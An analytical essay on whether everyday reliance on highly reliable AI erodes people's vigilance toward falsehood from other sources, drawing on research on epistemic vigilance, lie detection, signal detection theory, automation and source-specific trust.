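# Does Relying on Highly Reliable AI Make People Less Alert to Falsehood from Other Sources?

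## What epistemic vigilance is and how its loss would show

Epistemic vigilance means evaluating information, and whoever communicates it, before accepting it. People exercise it when they ask whether a salesman has a reason to exaggerate, or notice that a friend's story does not fit something they already know. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) set out the idea, drawing on philosophy, linguistics and psychology, and the term has since become the usual name for people's defences against being misinformed.

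About half of American adults report using AI chatbots, and about 42% of those users search for information with them, according to a Pew survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). On many subjects the answers are now nearly always right. Someone who consults such a source every day and hardly ever catches it in an error has little reason to keep doubting it. The worry is that this person will also become less alert to falsehood from other sources. That would be a form of carry-over, a change in how a person judges one source that comes from experience with a different one. Some writers expect vigilance to erode generally. Others expect people to relax toward the AI but stay as wary as before of everyone else, and a third group thinks that people with a reliable adviser at hand become harder to fool.

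### Checking the speaker and checking the claim

Sperber and colleagues start from a conflict of interest between listeners and speakers. A listener wants information that is true and relevant, while a speaker wants to produce some effect in the listener and does best to say whatever will produce it, true or false. These interests often overlap but rarely coincide exactly, so a listener who believed everything would be easy to exploit. People still communicate constantly, which Sperber and colleagues take as a sign that people calibrate their trust well enough for communication to benefit both sides on average.

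Vigilance in this sense is different from distrust. Sperber and colleagues call it the opposite of blind trust and compare it to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust one another not to collide, but they still watch where others are heading. This monitoring is usually too slight to notice, and it increases when someone absent-minded or aggressive comes along. A walker who pays little attention on an empty street has not lost the ability to watch for others, and in the same way, a person who rarely checks a highly reliable AI has not necessarily lost vigilance. The harm would come if years of relying on the AI left that person unable, or just not inclined, to watch for falsehood from other sources.

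Some of this monitoring concerns the source. A good informant must be competent enough to have real information and benevolent enough to intend to share it. Both qualities vary with the subject and the occasion. A person may reasonably trust a friend's opinion of Japanese prints, but trust it less when the friend has one to sell. Tracking reliability this closely takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression of whether someone is trustworthy, which they form very quickly. In one experiment that Sperber and colleagues describe, trustworthiness ratings made after seeing a face for a tenth of a second had a correlation of 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. Reliance on general impressions is one reason to take carry-over seriously, since an impression that spreads from one topic to another might also spread from one source to another. The spread between sources is a guess,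 and the experiments on faces do not test it.

The rest of the monitoring concerns content, or whether a claim is plausible whoever makes it. To understand a sentence, a listener has to call up some relevant background beliefs, and Sperber and colleagues argue that this process reveals contradictions with those beliefs with little extra effort. How the listener responds to a contradiction depends on the source. If a drunk in the street announces that there is a white elephant around the corner, the listener dismisses the claim. If a man who looks about twenty says he is 29, the listener drops his own weakly held estimate. A conflict between a trusted source and a firmly held belief is harder to resolve, because the listener has to either trust the source less or revise the belief.

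A very reliable AI puts its users in that hard case repeatedly, and the better its record, the more often it is sensible to defer to it. So the check on content is not independent of the check on the source. There is some evidence that the first, automatic part of the content check is robust. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, cites reading experiments in which people slowed down at claims that contradicted their knowledge, even when the task required them to ignore the contradiction. Kubsch separates this check from the disposition to act on its results, and the disposition seems more likely to weaken. A user might still notice that a claim seems wrong but get into the habit of letting it pass.

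### How much there is to lose

Any loss of vigilance has to be measured against how vigilant people were to begin with, which is less than most would suppose. According to communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people presume that others are honest and do not consider the possibility of deception until something triggers the thought. Levine first saw this tendency as lazy thinking but later came to see it as useful, reasoning that communication could not work without it and that most people are honest most of the time. Researchers can measure this default as truth bias, a tendency to judge more claims true than are true, or to believe unless given a reason to doubt.

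Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, argues that when nobody prompts people to think about lying, they catch almost no lies in real time. His favourite example comes from psychology experiments, where an assistant often poses as another participant and the real participants almost never suspect it.

This is hard to reconcile with the account from Sperber and colleagues, in which people always monitor what they are told to some degree. They ask how people could otherwise recognise when to be suspicious. Part of the disagreement is about experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, whose participants learned supposed Hopi words from sentences such as "A Monishna is a star" and then saw a signal marking each sentence true or false. Participants whom he distracted during the signal tended to remember false sentences as true, as if they had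 believed each sentence at first and needed a further step to reject it. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants could infer nothing further from learning that a Monishna is not a star. When other researchers used statements whose falsehood mattered, such as "Patrick is a good father", participants no longer accepted them automatically. How well vigilance works overall is still disputed, and some philosophers, including Levy (2022) in *In Trust We Trust*, argue that people must trust by default to know much at all.

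When experimenters ask people to judge whether messages are true, people do slightly better than guessing. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), a meta-analysis of 206 documents and 24,483 judges, provides the standard figures. In a typical study, about forty people with no training or equipment each judged 16 short messages from strangers, about half of them lies. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They correctly labelled 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, which reflects truth bias. No sample averaged above 73%, and once Bond and DePaulo allowed for sampling error, the studies differed by only a few percentage points.

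People could still lose useful vigilance despite these results. The studies measure how well people judge strangers over a minute or so, mostly from recordings and usually with nothing to check the statements against. The little skill the judges showed came largely from the words. Those who saw silent video were right 50.5% of the time, compared with 54% for those who also heard the speaker. Levine holds that people catch lies much better outside the laboratory than the experiments suggest, because they weigh motives, compare a story with facts they know or can look up, and ask whether it is plausible. If he is right, a loss of vigilance would do little harm by making people worse at reading faces, which never helped them much, and more harm by making them slower to become suspicious when they should be and less likely to check what they are told.

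### Three kinds of falsehood

The falsehoods that might slip past a less alert person come from different places, and they call on different parts of vigilance.

Sperber and colleagues mainly had in mind human deceivers, such as fraudsters, manipulative acquaintances and dishonest sellers. A deceiver may be perfectly competent, so the listener needs to judge motive, which means remembering that the speaker could gain from being believed.

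People who share false content, such as invented news, often believe it, so nothing in their manner or motives reveals that it is false. The reader has to rely on the content's plausibility and on knowledge of where it came from.

Less reliable AI models are a third case. They can mislead without any intent to deceive, so users need to judge their competence, but the usual signs of competence are little help. Among people, fluent and well-organised talk on a hard subject usually takes some knowledge. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, observes that a language model delivers false statements with the same grammatical polish as accurate ones. A weak model can sound as assured as a strong one, and a user who has learned to trust the strong one may extend that trust to the weak one.

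Evidence about one of these cases does not settle the others. Bond and DePaulo's 54% is how often people correctly judged whether strangers were lying or telling the truth, in person or on tape, so it doesn't show how well people spot a false headline or a wrong answer from a chatbot.

### What "highly reliable" means in late 2026

An AI's reliability also varies from task to task. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research-level problems in theoretical physics, each with an answer that is hard to guess and easy to verify. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and a physicist from a neighbouring specialty considerably longer. Working alone, with web search and able to run its own calculations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the final answers right at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Without internet access, it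 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 each got 92%.

A month later McQue reported for NPR on a test of seven AI products that answered ordinary voters' questions before the American midterm elections. On voting logistics, such as deadlines and required steps, 13.9% of the answers were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. The rates differed widely by product, with one answer in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026), the announcement from the nonprofit that commissioned the test, also describes significant gaps between answers to English and Spanish questions. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

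The two tests are not directly comparable, because the physicists gave agents well-posed problems and a full set of tools, while the election researchers put everyday questions to consumer products. But users don't see these differences, and the pattern is the opposite of what experience with people would suggest. A person who could work out the behaviour of a black-string spacetime could surely look up a registration deadline. General impressions of competence work tolerably well for judging human experts, but they are a poor guide to AI systems.

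Reliability also varies between models on the same task. In the physics test, Chandra and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra inside Codex, a program that gives models access to tools. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an openly available Chinese model, scored 54% in the same program. A physicist who switched from GPT-6 Astra to DeepSeek would go from about one wrong answer in fifty to nearly one in two, while using much the same software.

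Users therefore need calibrated trust, which matches how reliable a source is on the matter at hand. The idea comes from research on how people work with automated systems, where trusting a system more than its reliability warrants leads to over-reliance and trusting it less leads to under-reliance. Kubsch reasonably adds that nobody can see a system's true reliability, so it is fairer to judge people by how they use the evidence they have. On this view, someone who believes an answer because it sounded confident is badly calibrated even if the answer turns out to be right.

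People with calibrated trust can check a reliable source much less often. A user who stops checking an AI's arithmetic because it has been right a thousand times is behaving sensibly, but an observer who counted only how often she checks would record a decline in vigilance. Distinguishing a sensible adjustment from a real loss of vigilance requires a more exact description of people's judgments.

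### Skill and threshold

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, can represent a listener's overall impression of how false a claim seems as a single number, x. This number sums up everything the listener has noticed, from an implausible detail to a shifty pause. It is a noisy guide to whether the claim is false, because some true claims sound more suspicious than some lies.

Suppose next that the scores of true claims form a bell curve centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the scores of false claims form a bell curve of the same shape centred higher, at d′ ("d-prime"). The distance between the centres is the listener's sensitivity, which is how well she tells false claims from true ones, regardless of how readily she doubts claims in general. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and she is guessing. At d′ = 1 they overlap a good deal, but false claims tend to seem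 falser than true ones.

She still has to decide, so she needs a threshold for how much evidence of falsehood is enough to reject a claim. Any threshold will lead to some mistakes. If she sets it low, she will reject many lies but also many truths. Raising it means accepting more of both.

The best place for it depends on the base rate of falsehood, p, which is the share of claims from a source or setting that are false. Take a claim that produces the impression x, and assume that believing a lie and rejecting a truth are equally costly. The listener should reject the claim if, among all the claims that would give her that impression, more are false than true. The false ones are in proportion to p times the height of the upper curve at x, and the true ones to (1−p) times the height of the lower curve. For bell curves of this shape, the height of the upper curve divided by that of the lower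 is e raised to the power d′x − d′²/2. She should therefore reject the claim when that ratio exceeds (1−p)/p. Taking logarithms and solving for x gives the best threshold:

threshold = d′/2 + ln((1−p)/p) / d′

The first term is the midpoint between the two curves. The second corrects for how often the listener expects claims to be false. If half of all claims are false, the logarithm is zero and the best threshold is the midpoint. If falsehoods are rarer, the best threshold is higher.

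A listener with d′ = 1 is a good deal better at telling lies from truths than the judges in the lie-detection studies. If she expects 50% of claims to be false, she sets her threshold at 0.5, catches about 69% of lies and rejects 31% of truths. If she expects only 20% to be false, the formula puts her threshold at 0.5 + ln 4, or about 1.89, and she catches only about 19% of lies, though her skill has not changed. She also rejects only 3% of truths, so if her expectation is correct, she misjudges about 19 in every hundred claims instead of the 31 she would misjudge with the old threshold. But if she keeps the new threshold where half the claims are false, she is right 58% of the time, when she could have been right 69% of the time with the old one.

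For a source as good as GPT-6 Astra was on the physics problems, with p around 2%, the same listener's best threshold is about 4.4, and she would catch fewer than one error in a thousand. If she then switched to a model that was wrong 46% of the time, she would catch 63% of its errors if she reset her threshold to suit, but almost none if she kept the old one.

Real listeners are in a weaker position, with an average d′ of only 0.24 in Bond and DePaulo's data. For a listener with that d′ who expects 20% of statements to be lies, the formula gives a best threshold near 5.9, so high that the listener would in practice believe everything. This result is calculated, not observed in an experiment, but it supports Levine's view that a truth default is a sound policy for people who are poor at spotting lies and live among mostly honest speakers. It depends heavily on the assumption that believing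 a lie and rejecting a truth do equal harm. If believing a lie did four times as much harm, the best threshold for someone expecting 20% lies would return to the midpoint, which is why it makes sense to be warier of a stranger asking for bank details than of one giving directions.

Expectations affect judgments of honesty. In *Lies, Damn Lies, and Expectations*, Street and Richardson (2014) told raters that 20%, 50% or 80% of the speakers they were about to watch would be truthful, and asked them to judge from moment to moment whether each speaker was lying. The stated rate influenced their judgments early in a statement. Across the studies that Bond and DePaulo collected, groups that caught more lies also tended to mistake more truths for lies. Bond and DePaulo concluded that the differences between studies came largely from raters' thresholds for calling a statement a lie, and much less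 from their ability to tell lies from truths.

### Reading a fall in detection

Suppose that after a year of using a reliable AI, a person catches 40% of lies, down from 69%. Two quite different changes could explain the drop, as the following calculations show.

| Listener | d′ | Threshold | Lies caught | Truths wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, expecting 50% falsehoods | 1 | 0.50 | 69% | 31% |
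| Later, same skill, expecting 32% falsehoods | 1 | 1.25 | 40% | 10% |
| Later, same threshold, skill reduced | 0.24 | 0.50 | 40% | 31% |

A listener will reject fewer lies if their threshold for accepting claims has fallen or if they have become less sensitive to the difference between truth and falsehood. With a lower threshold, they also accept more true claims, whereas with lower sensitivity they reject as many true claims as before. An experiment that uses only false claims therefore cannot distinguish the two changes, and neither can a survey of how sceptical people feel. The two can also occur together, and perhaps are likely to, since someone who has become worse at spotting errors may also have come to expect fewer of them.

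A badly set threshold and a loss of sensitivity need different remedies. A threshold that is wrong for its setting can be corrected with information, such as a warning that this caller may be a fraudster or that this model is wrong nearly half the time on this kind of problem. Warnings don't improve sensitivity. In the experiments that Levine reviews, making people suspicious led them to catch more lies but also to misjudge more truths, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. A general warning to people who had lost sensitivity would therefore make them more suspicious of everyone, including honest sources, but no better at telling who was lying. Restoring sensitivity would take longer. Kubsch ties it to what people know about the subject, since a claim can only clash with knowledge the listener has. On that account, people would need to rebuild that knowledge or practise on real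 cases with ground-truth feedback, learning the correct answer after each judgment.

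## The case that reliable AI weakens vigilance

A listener's expectations set her threshold for doubting a claim, and her knowledge and practice maintain her sensitivity to falsehood. Regular use of a highly reliable AI could change both. After a long run of true answers, she may come to expect truth, and she no longer does much of the checking that kept her in practice. Writers who expect vigilance to erode think these changes will also affect how she judges other sources.

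Maynard states the view most directly. He grants that accurate answers can do a great deal of good, such as for a patient with no doctor nearby. But he thinks the way people take in answers matters even when the answers are right, because it "generalizes to contexts where the content may not be". On this view, a better AI would not solve the problem and could make it worse. Stein, in *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an essay he wrote with the help of chatbots, argues that improvements in reliability encourage "learned carelessness", since users infer from past success that they need not check.

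Reliable AI might weaken vigilance in at least three ways, which writers often conflate. People might come to expect truth from everyone, lose practice at spotting falsehood, or rely on the AI to evaluate claims and stop doing so unprompted. Each should affect their judgments differently.

### Coming to expect truth

The rarer a listener thinks falsehoods are, the more evidence she should need before rejecting a claim. If she keeps a separate estimate for each source, a reliable AI will raise that threshold only for the AI's claims. The argument that it also makes her less vigilant toward other sources depends on her combining her sources, at least partly, into one general estimate of how often claims are false.

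In the earlier example, the listener with d′ = 1 hears claims from people, 20% of which are false. With her threshold at about 1.89, she catches 19% of those falsehoods. If half of all the claims she hears instead come from an AI that is wrong 2% of the time, and she applies a single rate of falsehood to both sources, she will expect 11% of claims to be false. Her threshold will rise to about 2.59, and she will catch fewer than 6% of the falsehoods she hears from people.

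In everyday dealings, this only slightly increases her errors, because she also rejects almost no truths now. She misjudges about 19.3 of every hundred claims from people, up from 18.6. The harm is greater where falsehoods are common. In an inbox where half the messages are scams, she would be right 53% of the time, compared with 58% at her old threshold and 69% at the best one. The harm is also greater where believing a single lie could empty a bank account. All of this assumes pooling, which experiments with news feeds can test.

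If reliable AI weakens vigilance by raising people's threshold for judging a claim false, that threshold should rise even for sources that have nothing to do with AI, while people's ability to tell truth from falsehood stays the same. They would miss more lies and wrongly reject fewer truths. Recovery should be quick, since accurate information is enough to reset a threshold.

Vigilance might recover more slowly if trust is more than an estimate of reliability. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen describes a form of trust in which a person relies on something and puts its reliability out of mind. The person is disposed to accept what the source delivers and also to deflect questions about whether to accept it. His best example is a climber who knows that modern ropes do not break in normal use but still worries halfway up the wall. In a well-known training method, climbers jump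 off repeatedly until they are bored. They already had good evidence that the rope was safe, but the repetition gets them to stop thinking about it.

Thousands of correct answers might do the same for an AI's users. Someone in that state has no 2% estimate to revise, and Nguyen holds that such trust resists minor contrary evidence. A person who trusts a friend's knowledge of film does not lose that trust over one mistake about a cast. So thresholds might stay the same through several small warnings and then change suddenly. Nguyen describes such a change in himself after a driver swerved across a country road and hit his car head-on. His opinion of the average driver's goodwill stayed the same, but he could no longer drive without being suspicious of other cars.

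The story is also an example of carry-over, since one driver's failure changed how he regarded all the others. But it is a single anecdote about suspicion spreading, which may well happen more easily than trust spreading. The rest of Nguyen's account supports the erosion view less. He defines trust in an information source as trust within a particular domain, and says he trusts the pavement while distrusting swampy ground. That explains how someone could stop questioning an AI, but not why she would stop questioning a salesman. He worries about people who adopt every new technology too readily, and they might well extend their trust from a strong AI model to a weak one.

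### Losing practice

The classic argument about lost practice comes from Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*. Bainbridge, a psychologist, was writing about process plants where automatic systems handled routine control and human operators watched in case something went wrong. She argued that automation takes away the practice operators need for the work still left to them. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level in a few smooth moves, without a novice's overshooting and correcting, but may lose that skill after a long time spent only watching. The operator will also have to take over when the plant is behaving strangely and the job requires more skill than usual.

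Bainbridge argued that people also retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that they develop working knowledge of a process only through use and feedback. She suspected that automated plants at the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Her "final irony" was that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

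Applied to claims, the argument would be that a user whose AI gives one false answer in fifty learns from that answer only if she finds out it was false. Meanwhile, she does less looking up and comparing than she would without the AI. After some years, she would be worse at telling true from false, and she would discover this only when she had to judge something on her own.

This argument applies a point about operating valves and alarms to judging testimony, and the two differ in important ways. An operator can practise controlling the plant only at the plant, whereas AI users can still practise judging claims they hear from colleagues, relatives and advertisers all day. Feedback on lies was also scarce before AI, since a person who misses a lie usually doesn't find out, so people's skill at detecting lies cannot have depended heavily on feedback. Bainbridge also cites "vigilance" studies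 which found that even motivated people cannot watch a display on which little happens for much more than half an hour, but those studies measured sustained visual attention, which has little in common with epistemic vigilance.

The argument is stronger when applied to knowledge, which Kubsch thinks sensitivity depends on. A person who asks an AI about medicine for ten years, and never has to work anything out, may end up with less medical knowledge that a quack's claims could contradict. Bainbridge raised a similar doubt about computer displays. She wondered how much operators would learn about a process if the information was presented so well that they didn't have to think about it.

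Evidence that AI use weakens thinking in general is uneven. Maynard discusses a survey of 666 people in which those who used AI tools more often scored lower on critical thinking, but he notes that less critical people may instead be drawn to heavy use. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) improves on such surveys by using randomised trials to measure how people perform after AI help is removed, though performing a task unaided is quite different from spotting another person's lie.

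Lost practice should lower sensitivity but need not move the threshold, so people would miss more lies while rejecting about as many truths as before. They should get worse only at the kinds of judgment they stopped practicing. Someone who uses AI for legal questions but still haggles at a market every week should be as good as ever at judging sellers' claims. Recovery should be slow and require practice with feedback on whether their judgments were correct. Bainbridge similarly suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or else train on simulators. Young people who have always had a reliable AI might never build the skill, and a study measuring decline in individuals would not detect that.

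### Handing over evaluation

A user who asks an AI for a fact can still evaluate the answer. Maynard is more concerned about questions such as "is this argument good?" or "should I trust this source?", where the user asks the AI to do the evaluating. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of human-like AI, similarly distinguishes delegation that takes away opportunities to practise a skill from cases where users stop doing the reasoning needed to assess the output.

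Users can leave more or less of the work of evaluating claims to AI. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes an assisted form, in which the AI offers reasons and comparisons for the user to work through, and an automated form, in which the user takes little part. It also distinguishes users who deliberately seek a verdict from those who absorb one unintentionally. The assisted form probably keeps the habit of evaluation alive. AI agents that act without being asked might weaken that habit further. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns that curiosity and reflective judgment could atrophy if an agent solves problems before people have fully articulated them.

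Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call the extreme case "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts the AI's judgment with minimal scrutiny. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Participants with access to a chatbot consulted it on more than half of the trials. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, people with access scored 25 percentage points higher than people without it when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also raised their confidence, even after errors.

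The drop in accuracy does not by itself prove surrender, because a sensible person who knew that chatbots usually get such puzzles right would show some of the same pattern. The third experiment is stronger evidence because Shaw and Nave paid participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. Participants therefore had a reason to check and evidence that the chatbot could fail, yet a faulty chatbot still lowered their accuracy. But the experiments measured trust only in the chatbot that participants were using, and participants did not then judge claims from other sources.

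The important question for the erosion view is what people who have handed evaluation over to AI do when no AI is involved. Such a person might keep all her knowledge and the automatic check that Kubsch describes, but not follow up when a claim seems odd. She would still judge a claim as well as ever if someone asked her whether it was true.

This makes the process hard to detect. Suppose the listener with d′ = 1 and a threshold of 0.5, who catches 69% of lies and rejects 31% of truths, now evaluates only half of what she hears and accepts the rest. She will catch about 35% of lies and reject about 15% of truths. A researcher who fitted the standard model to those results would conclude that her d′ had fallen to 0.62 and her threshold had risen to about 1.02, although neither had changed. Asking her to judge each claim would expose the mistake, because her old scores would return, but an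 experiment that always asked would never show that she skips evaluations when unprompted. Kubsch makes the same criticism of existing tests, which prompt the evaluation they are supposed to detect.

| Process | Threshold | Sensitivity | Truths wrongly rejected | What should restore detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coming to expect truth | Rises, including for other sources | Unchanged | Fewer | Learning how common falsehood is here; quick, unless trust has become a habit |
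| Losing practice | Need not move | Falls for the judgments given up | About as many | Practice with ground-truth feedback; slow |
| Handing over evaluation | Unchanged when someone asks for a judgment | Unchanged when someone asks for a judgment | Fewer, when nobody asks | A prompt to evaluate; immediate, but it may not last |

The processes could also reinforce one another, since people who rarely start evaluating a claim get little practice at it. But people may not have much of a habit of evaluation to lose. If Levine is right that they catch almost no lies unless something makes them suspicious, then handing evaluation over to AI can do harm mainly in situations where people still evaluate claims themselves, such as a large purchase or an unexpected call from the bank.

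### Traits that carry no information

Maynard's own hypothesis, the Cognitive Trojan Horse, tries to explain why vigilance might fail against language models in particular. A model really is fluent and helpful, and it has no commission to earn. Fluency and patient help are informative in a person because they take knowledge and effort, but a model produces them with almost no effort, whether its answer is good or bad. Maynard calls these traits of models "honest non-signals".

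Long experience has taught people to discount an advertiser's claim to be the best, because anyone can make it without effort and the advertiser obviously wants a sale. Maynard argues that people don't discount a model's answers in this way, because the answers seem to have taken effort, respond to the user's exact question, and come with no visible motive. He also argues that being vigilant means looking for reasons to doubt, so when a source gives none of the usual ones, people accept what it tells them by default. If he is right, even a perfectly accurate AI could pose a risk by making its users less vigilant.

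This argument gives fairly good support to the claim that the process generalizes to weaker AI models, which are as fluent and seem as disinterested as strong ones. It gives much less reason to expect trouble with human deceivers. A fraudster has a motive and may hesitate or contradict himself, and the idea of honest non-signals doesn't imply that people will stop noticing these things. Maynard compares an AI to a new pathogen that the immune system fails to recognize. The comparison works against the broader claim, because a pathogen doesn't weaken the immune system's defense against measles just by going unrecognized. Of the mechanisms he describes, only handing evaluation over to the AI offers a clear way that vigilance toward other sources could weaken.

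Maynard calls the framework "hypothesis-generating rather than hypothesis-confirming" and says that nobody has tested it directly. Researchers could test whether people believe AI text more than equally fluent human text, whether adding hedges and hesitations reduces the effect, and whether users miss flattery from an AI that they would notice from a person. He expects weaker effects where users have expertise, compare several sources or repeatedly see the AI fail, and he allows that people may learn to discount a model's fluency as they learned to discount advertising. Most of these tests would compare reactions to AI with reactions to people. His proposal to track whether long use of AI changes how much people evaluate claims comes closest to testing for carry-over to other sources, but it would have to include claims that did not come from an AI.

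*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026), a review by thirty researchers, presents the broadest version of the worry. It describes three ways AI could damage a society's capacity to form accurate beliefs: persuasion and manipulation, cognitive offloading, and feedback loops that narrow the range of ideas people and AI systems draw on. It argues that AI enables a different kind of offloading from earlier technologies and risks cognitive decline, and that the three mechanisms probably amplify one another. For instance, a person who has stopped evaluating claims would be easier to manipulate. The review does not treat this damage as inevitable, since it argues that AI could also improve people's beliefs to an unprecedented degree, though not by default.

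Those who hold the erosion view disagree about who is most at risk. Kubsch reports that Yang and colleagues describe well-prepared users who use AI critically and less-prepared ones who come to delegate everything. Maynard speculates that sophisticated users could be more vulnerable, because they use AI more, trust themselves to notice problems and are good at finding reasons for what they already believe. Shaw and Nave's results support Yang and colleagues, at least for trust in the chatbot itself. Participants who scored higher on fluid intelligence and on enjoyment of effortful thinking surrendered to it less.

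### The objection that trusting a reliable source is rational

Someone whose AI is right 98% of the time would have to check about fifty answers to find one error, so most of the checking would be wasted. Kubsch counts a user who checks everything as badly calibrated, just like one who checks nothing. Stein concedes that relying on the machine is often efficient, given the effort of verifying. Nguyen goes further and argues that creatures with limited minds have to trust without checking. People cannot re-derive every conclusion they remember, so they rely on memory without question, and they trust outside sources the same way. Nguyen, for example, buys whatever is on the shopping list he and his wife share on their phones.

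Even if it is rational to trust the AI, the erosion view could still be right, because it concerns vigilance toward other sources. A user may be right to expect truth from her AI but wrong to expect it from a stranger on the telephone. Lost practice is a more awkward case, because it can result from decisions that were each sensible. No single check would have been worth the time, but together the checks would have maintained a skill that might have been valuable.

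The claim that reliable AI weakens vigilance toward other sources requires evidence that people carry over a threshold for evaluating claims, or a habit of not evaluating them, from the AI to those sources, or that they lose the skill of evaluating. Evidence that people check a reliable AI less, or accept its occasional mistakes, is not enough, because people with well-calibrated trust would do both. A loss of skill matters only when the person judges alone. Someone who could ask a good AI about a suspicious caller might be safer than she was without it, provided she thinks to ask before she reads out her card number.

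## The case that vigilance stays specific to each source

People already deal with sources of very different reliability. A woman may take her husband's word about whether he will be home tonight, and almost always find him right, without therefore believing a used-car salesman. If she can judge those two separately, she can presumably do the same with an AI and a salesman. On this account, people judge each source by its own record, so thousands of correct answers from an AI increase their trust only in that AI.

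### Why vigilance might have evolved to discriminate

In *Not Born Yesterday*, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier gives the fullest defence of ordinary people's judgment, arguing that the gullible public is largely a myth. Mercier, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the concept of epistemic vigilance, attributes belief in false confessions and quack medicine to faults in mechanisms that otherwise work well.

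Mercier explains the evolutionary reasoning in an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*. Communication lasts only if both sides gain from it on average. Receivers who lost by listening would evolve to stop, much as animals that live in dark caves lose their sight. Mercier thinks humans started out wary and became more open to communication, whereas many people picture an arms race in which humans began gullible and slowly grew sceptical. Chimpanzees mostly ignore a person who points to help them find something, because they live among others they have little reason to trust. Humans can take in far more from one another because they check what they are told, which is why he calls the capacity "open vigilance".

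If Mercier has the order right, a person whose vigilance failed might believe less, as chimpanzees do, which is the opposite of what the erosion view predicts. This inference deserves little weight, because it applies a claim about the history of a species to one person's lifetime. Mercier's list of the checks he thinks people apply is more useful, because none of them concerns how truthful some other source has been. Upworthy Science's *In The Fake News Era, Are We Too Gullible?* summarises the list: people check whether a claim fits what they already believe, whether the argument makes sense, and whether the speaker shares their interests, knows the subject and has a reputation for honesty.

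Mercier also cites mass persuasion, which he thinks mostly fails. The University of New England's announcement of his talk *Not Born Yesterday* mentions examples from Nazi propaganda to American presidential campaigns. In the interview with Wiblin, he says that German officials in the Second World War tried to discredit the BBC because they knew Germans no longer believed official propaganda. If so, years of exposure to a bad source had not stopped listeners from believing a better one. But propaganda is a poor model for a reliable AI, because its failure suggests that people don't come to trust a source merely by hearing it often, whereas the worry is about AI that has earned their trust.

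Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* agrees with the book that people are discriminating but doubts that this makes deception rare or unsuccessful. The case that vigilance stays specific to each source depends only on people being discriminating.

Levy similarly argues that if people trusted indiscriminately, the unscrupulous would soon exploit them and trust would not last. Trust is still widespread, which he takes as very good reason to think that people are selective about whom they trust. They trust readily when little is at stake, and grow warier when the stakes rise or the speaker could gain by deceiving them. Most people have learned to ignore Nigerian prince scams, and most academics have learned to ignore requests for articles from journals they have never heard of, without becoming suspicious of their colleagues.

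Levy thinks this monitoring mostly goes unnoticed, and that people begin deliberate scrutiny only when it detects something suspicious. But part of his argument suggests that vigilance toward one source can affect vigilance toward others. He considers a reviewer who reads *Retraction Watch*, a website about withdrawn scientific papers, to become harder to fool, and predicts that she will start looking for problems in every paper she reviews. Her experience with some authors would then have changed how she treats others. He also thinks suspicion is hard to limit once it becomes deliberate, because the evidence about people is so ambiguous that a friendly manner starts to look manipulative and a memory lapse starts to look like a lie.

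Here, as in Nguyen's car crash, suspicion spreads rather than trust. But if reading about fraud can change a reviewer's standard for authors she has never met, reading thousands of accurate answers might change it too.

### Children who are told whom to doubt

Children begin to trust some informants more than others at an early age. The psychologist Fabrice Clément and his colleagues showed children aged three to five two puppets, one that always gave the right answer and another that gave strange answers. The four- and five-year-olds tended to prefer what the reliable puppet told them. But when it contradicted something they had seen, they tended to believe what they had seen, despite the puppet's good record.

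Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, tested honesty instead of competence. In their first study, even three-year-olds preferred a kind puppet's word to a mean one's. In the second, the experimenters said a puppet always lied. Three-year-olds tended to believe it anyway, while children of four and over worked out that the opposite of what it said was true. In the third, the experimenters said only that a puppet was mean and did not want the child to find a sweet. Children began to see through its lies at about four and kept improving through their fifth and sixth years.

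In *The Evolution of Testimony* (2013), the philosopher Kourken Michaelian objects that the experimenters told the children which puppet was unreliable or let them watch it fail. The children therefore didn't have to find out for themselves that someone was lying, which is harder than distrusting a known liar. He adds that in most conversations, listeners have no direct evidence of how trustworthy the speaker is. The experiments do support source-specific vigilance in one respect, since children who had learned about two sources kept them separate. But the puppets stood in for people, so the results don't show how a child would treat a robot or a voice assistant with the same record.

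### Adults and a lobbyist's table

Adults also reason differently about the same material when it comes from someone they distrust. *Beware of vested interests* (Gierth and Bromme, 2020) describes experiments by Copeland, Gunawan and Bies-Hernandez in which participants judged whether conclusions followed logically from a survey of a small town. Some conclusions came from a highly regarded member of the community and others from a corrupt local politician. Participants were better at rejecting invalid conclusions when they came from the politician, and about equally accurate on valid ones from either source. A second experiment, with a psychology professor and a mechanic who had not got into college, gave a similar result.

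The participants did not reject more of the valid conclusions, so they seem to have become more sensitive to error and not just more doubtful, probably because they put in more effort. The effect may not be general, though. Another researcher, Boucher, repeated the work and found the effect only among people who scored low on a test of reflective thinking.

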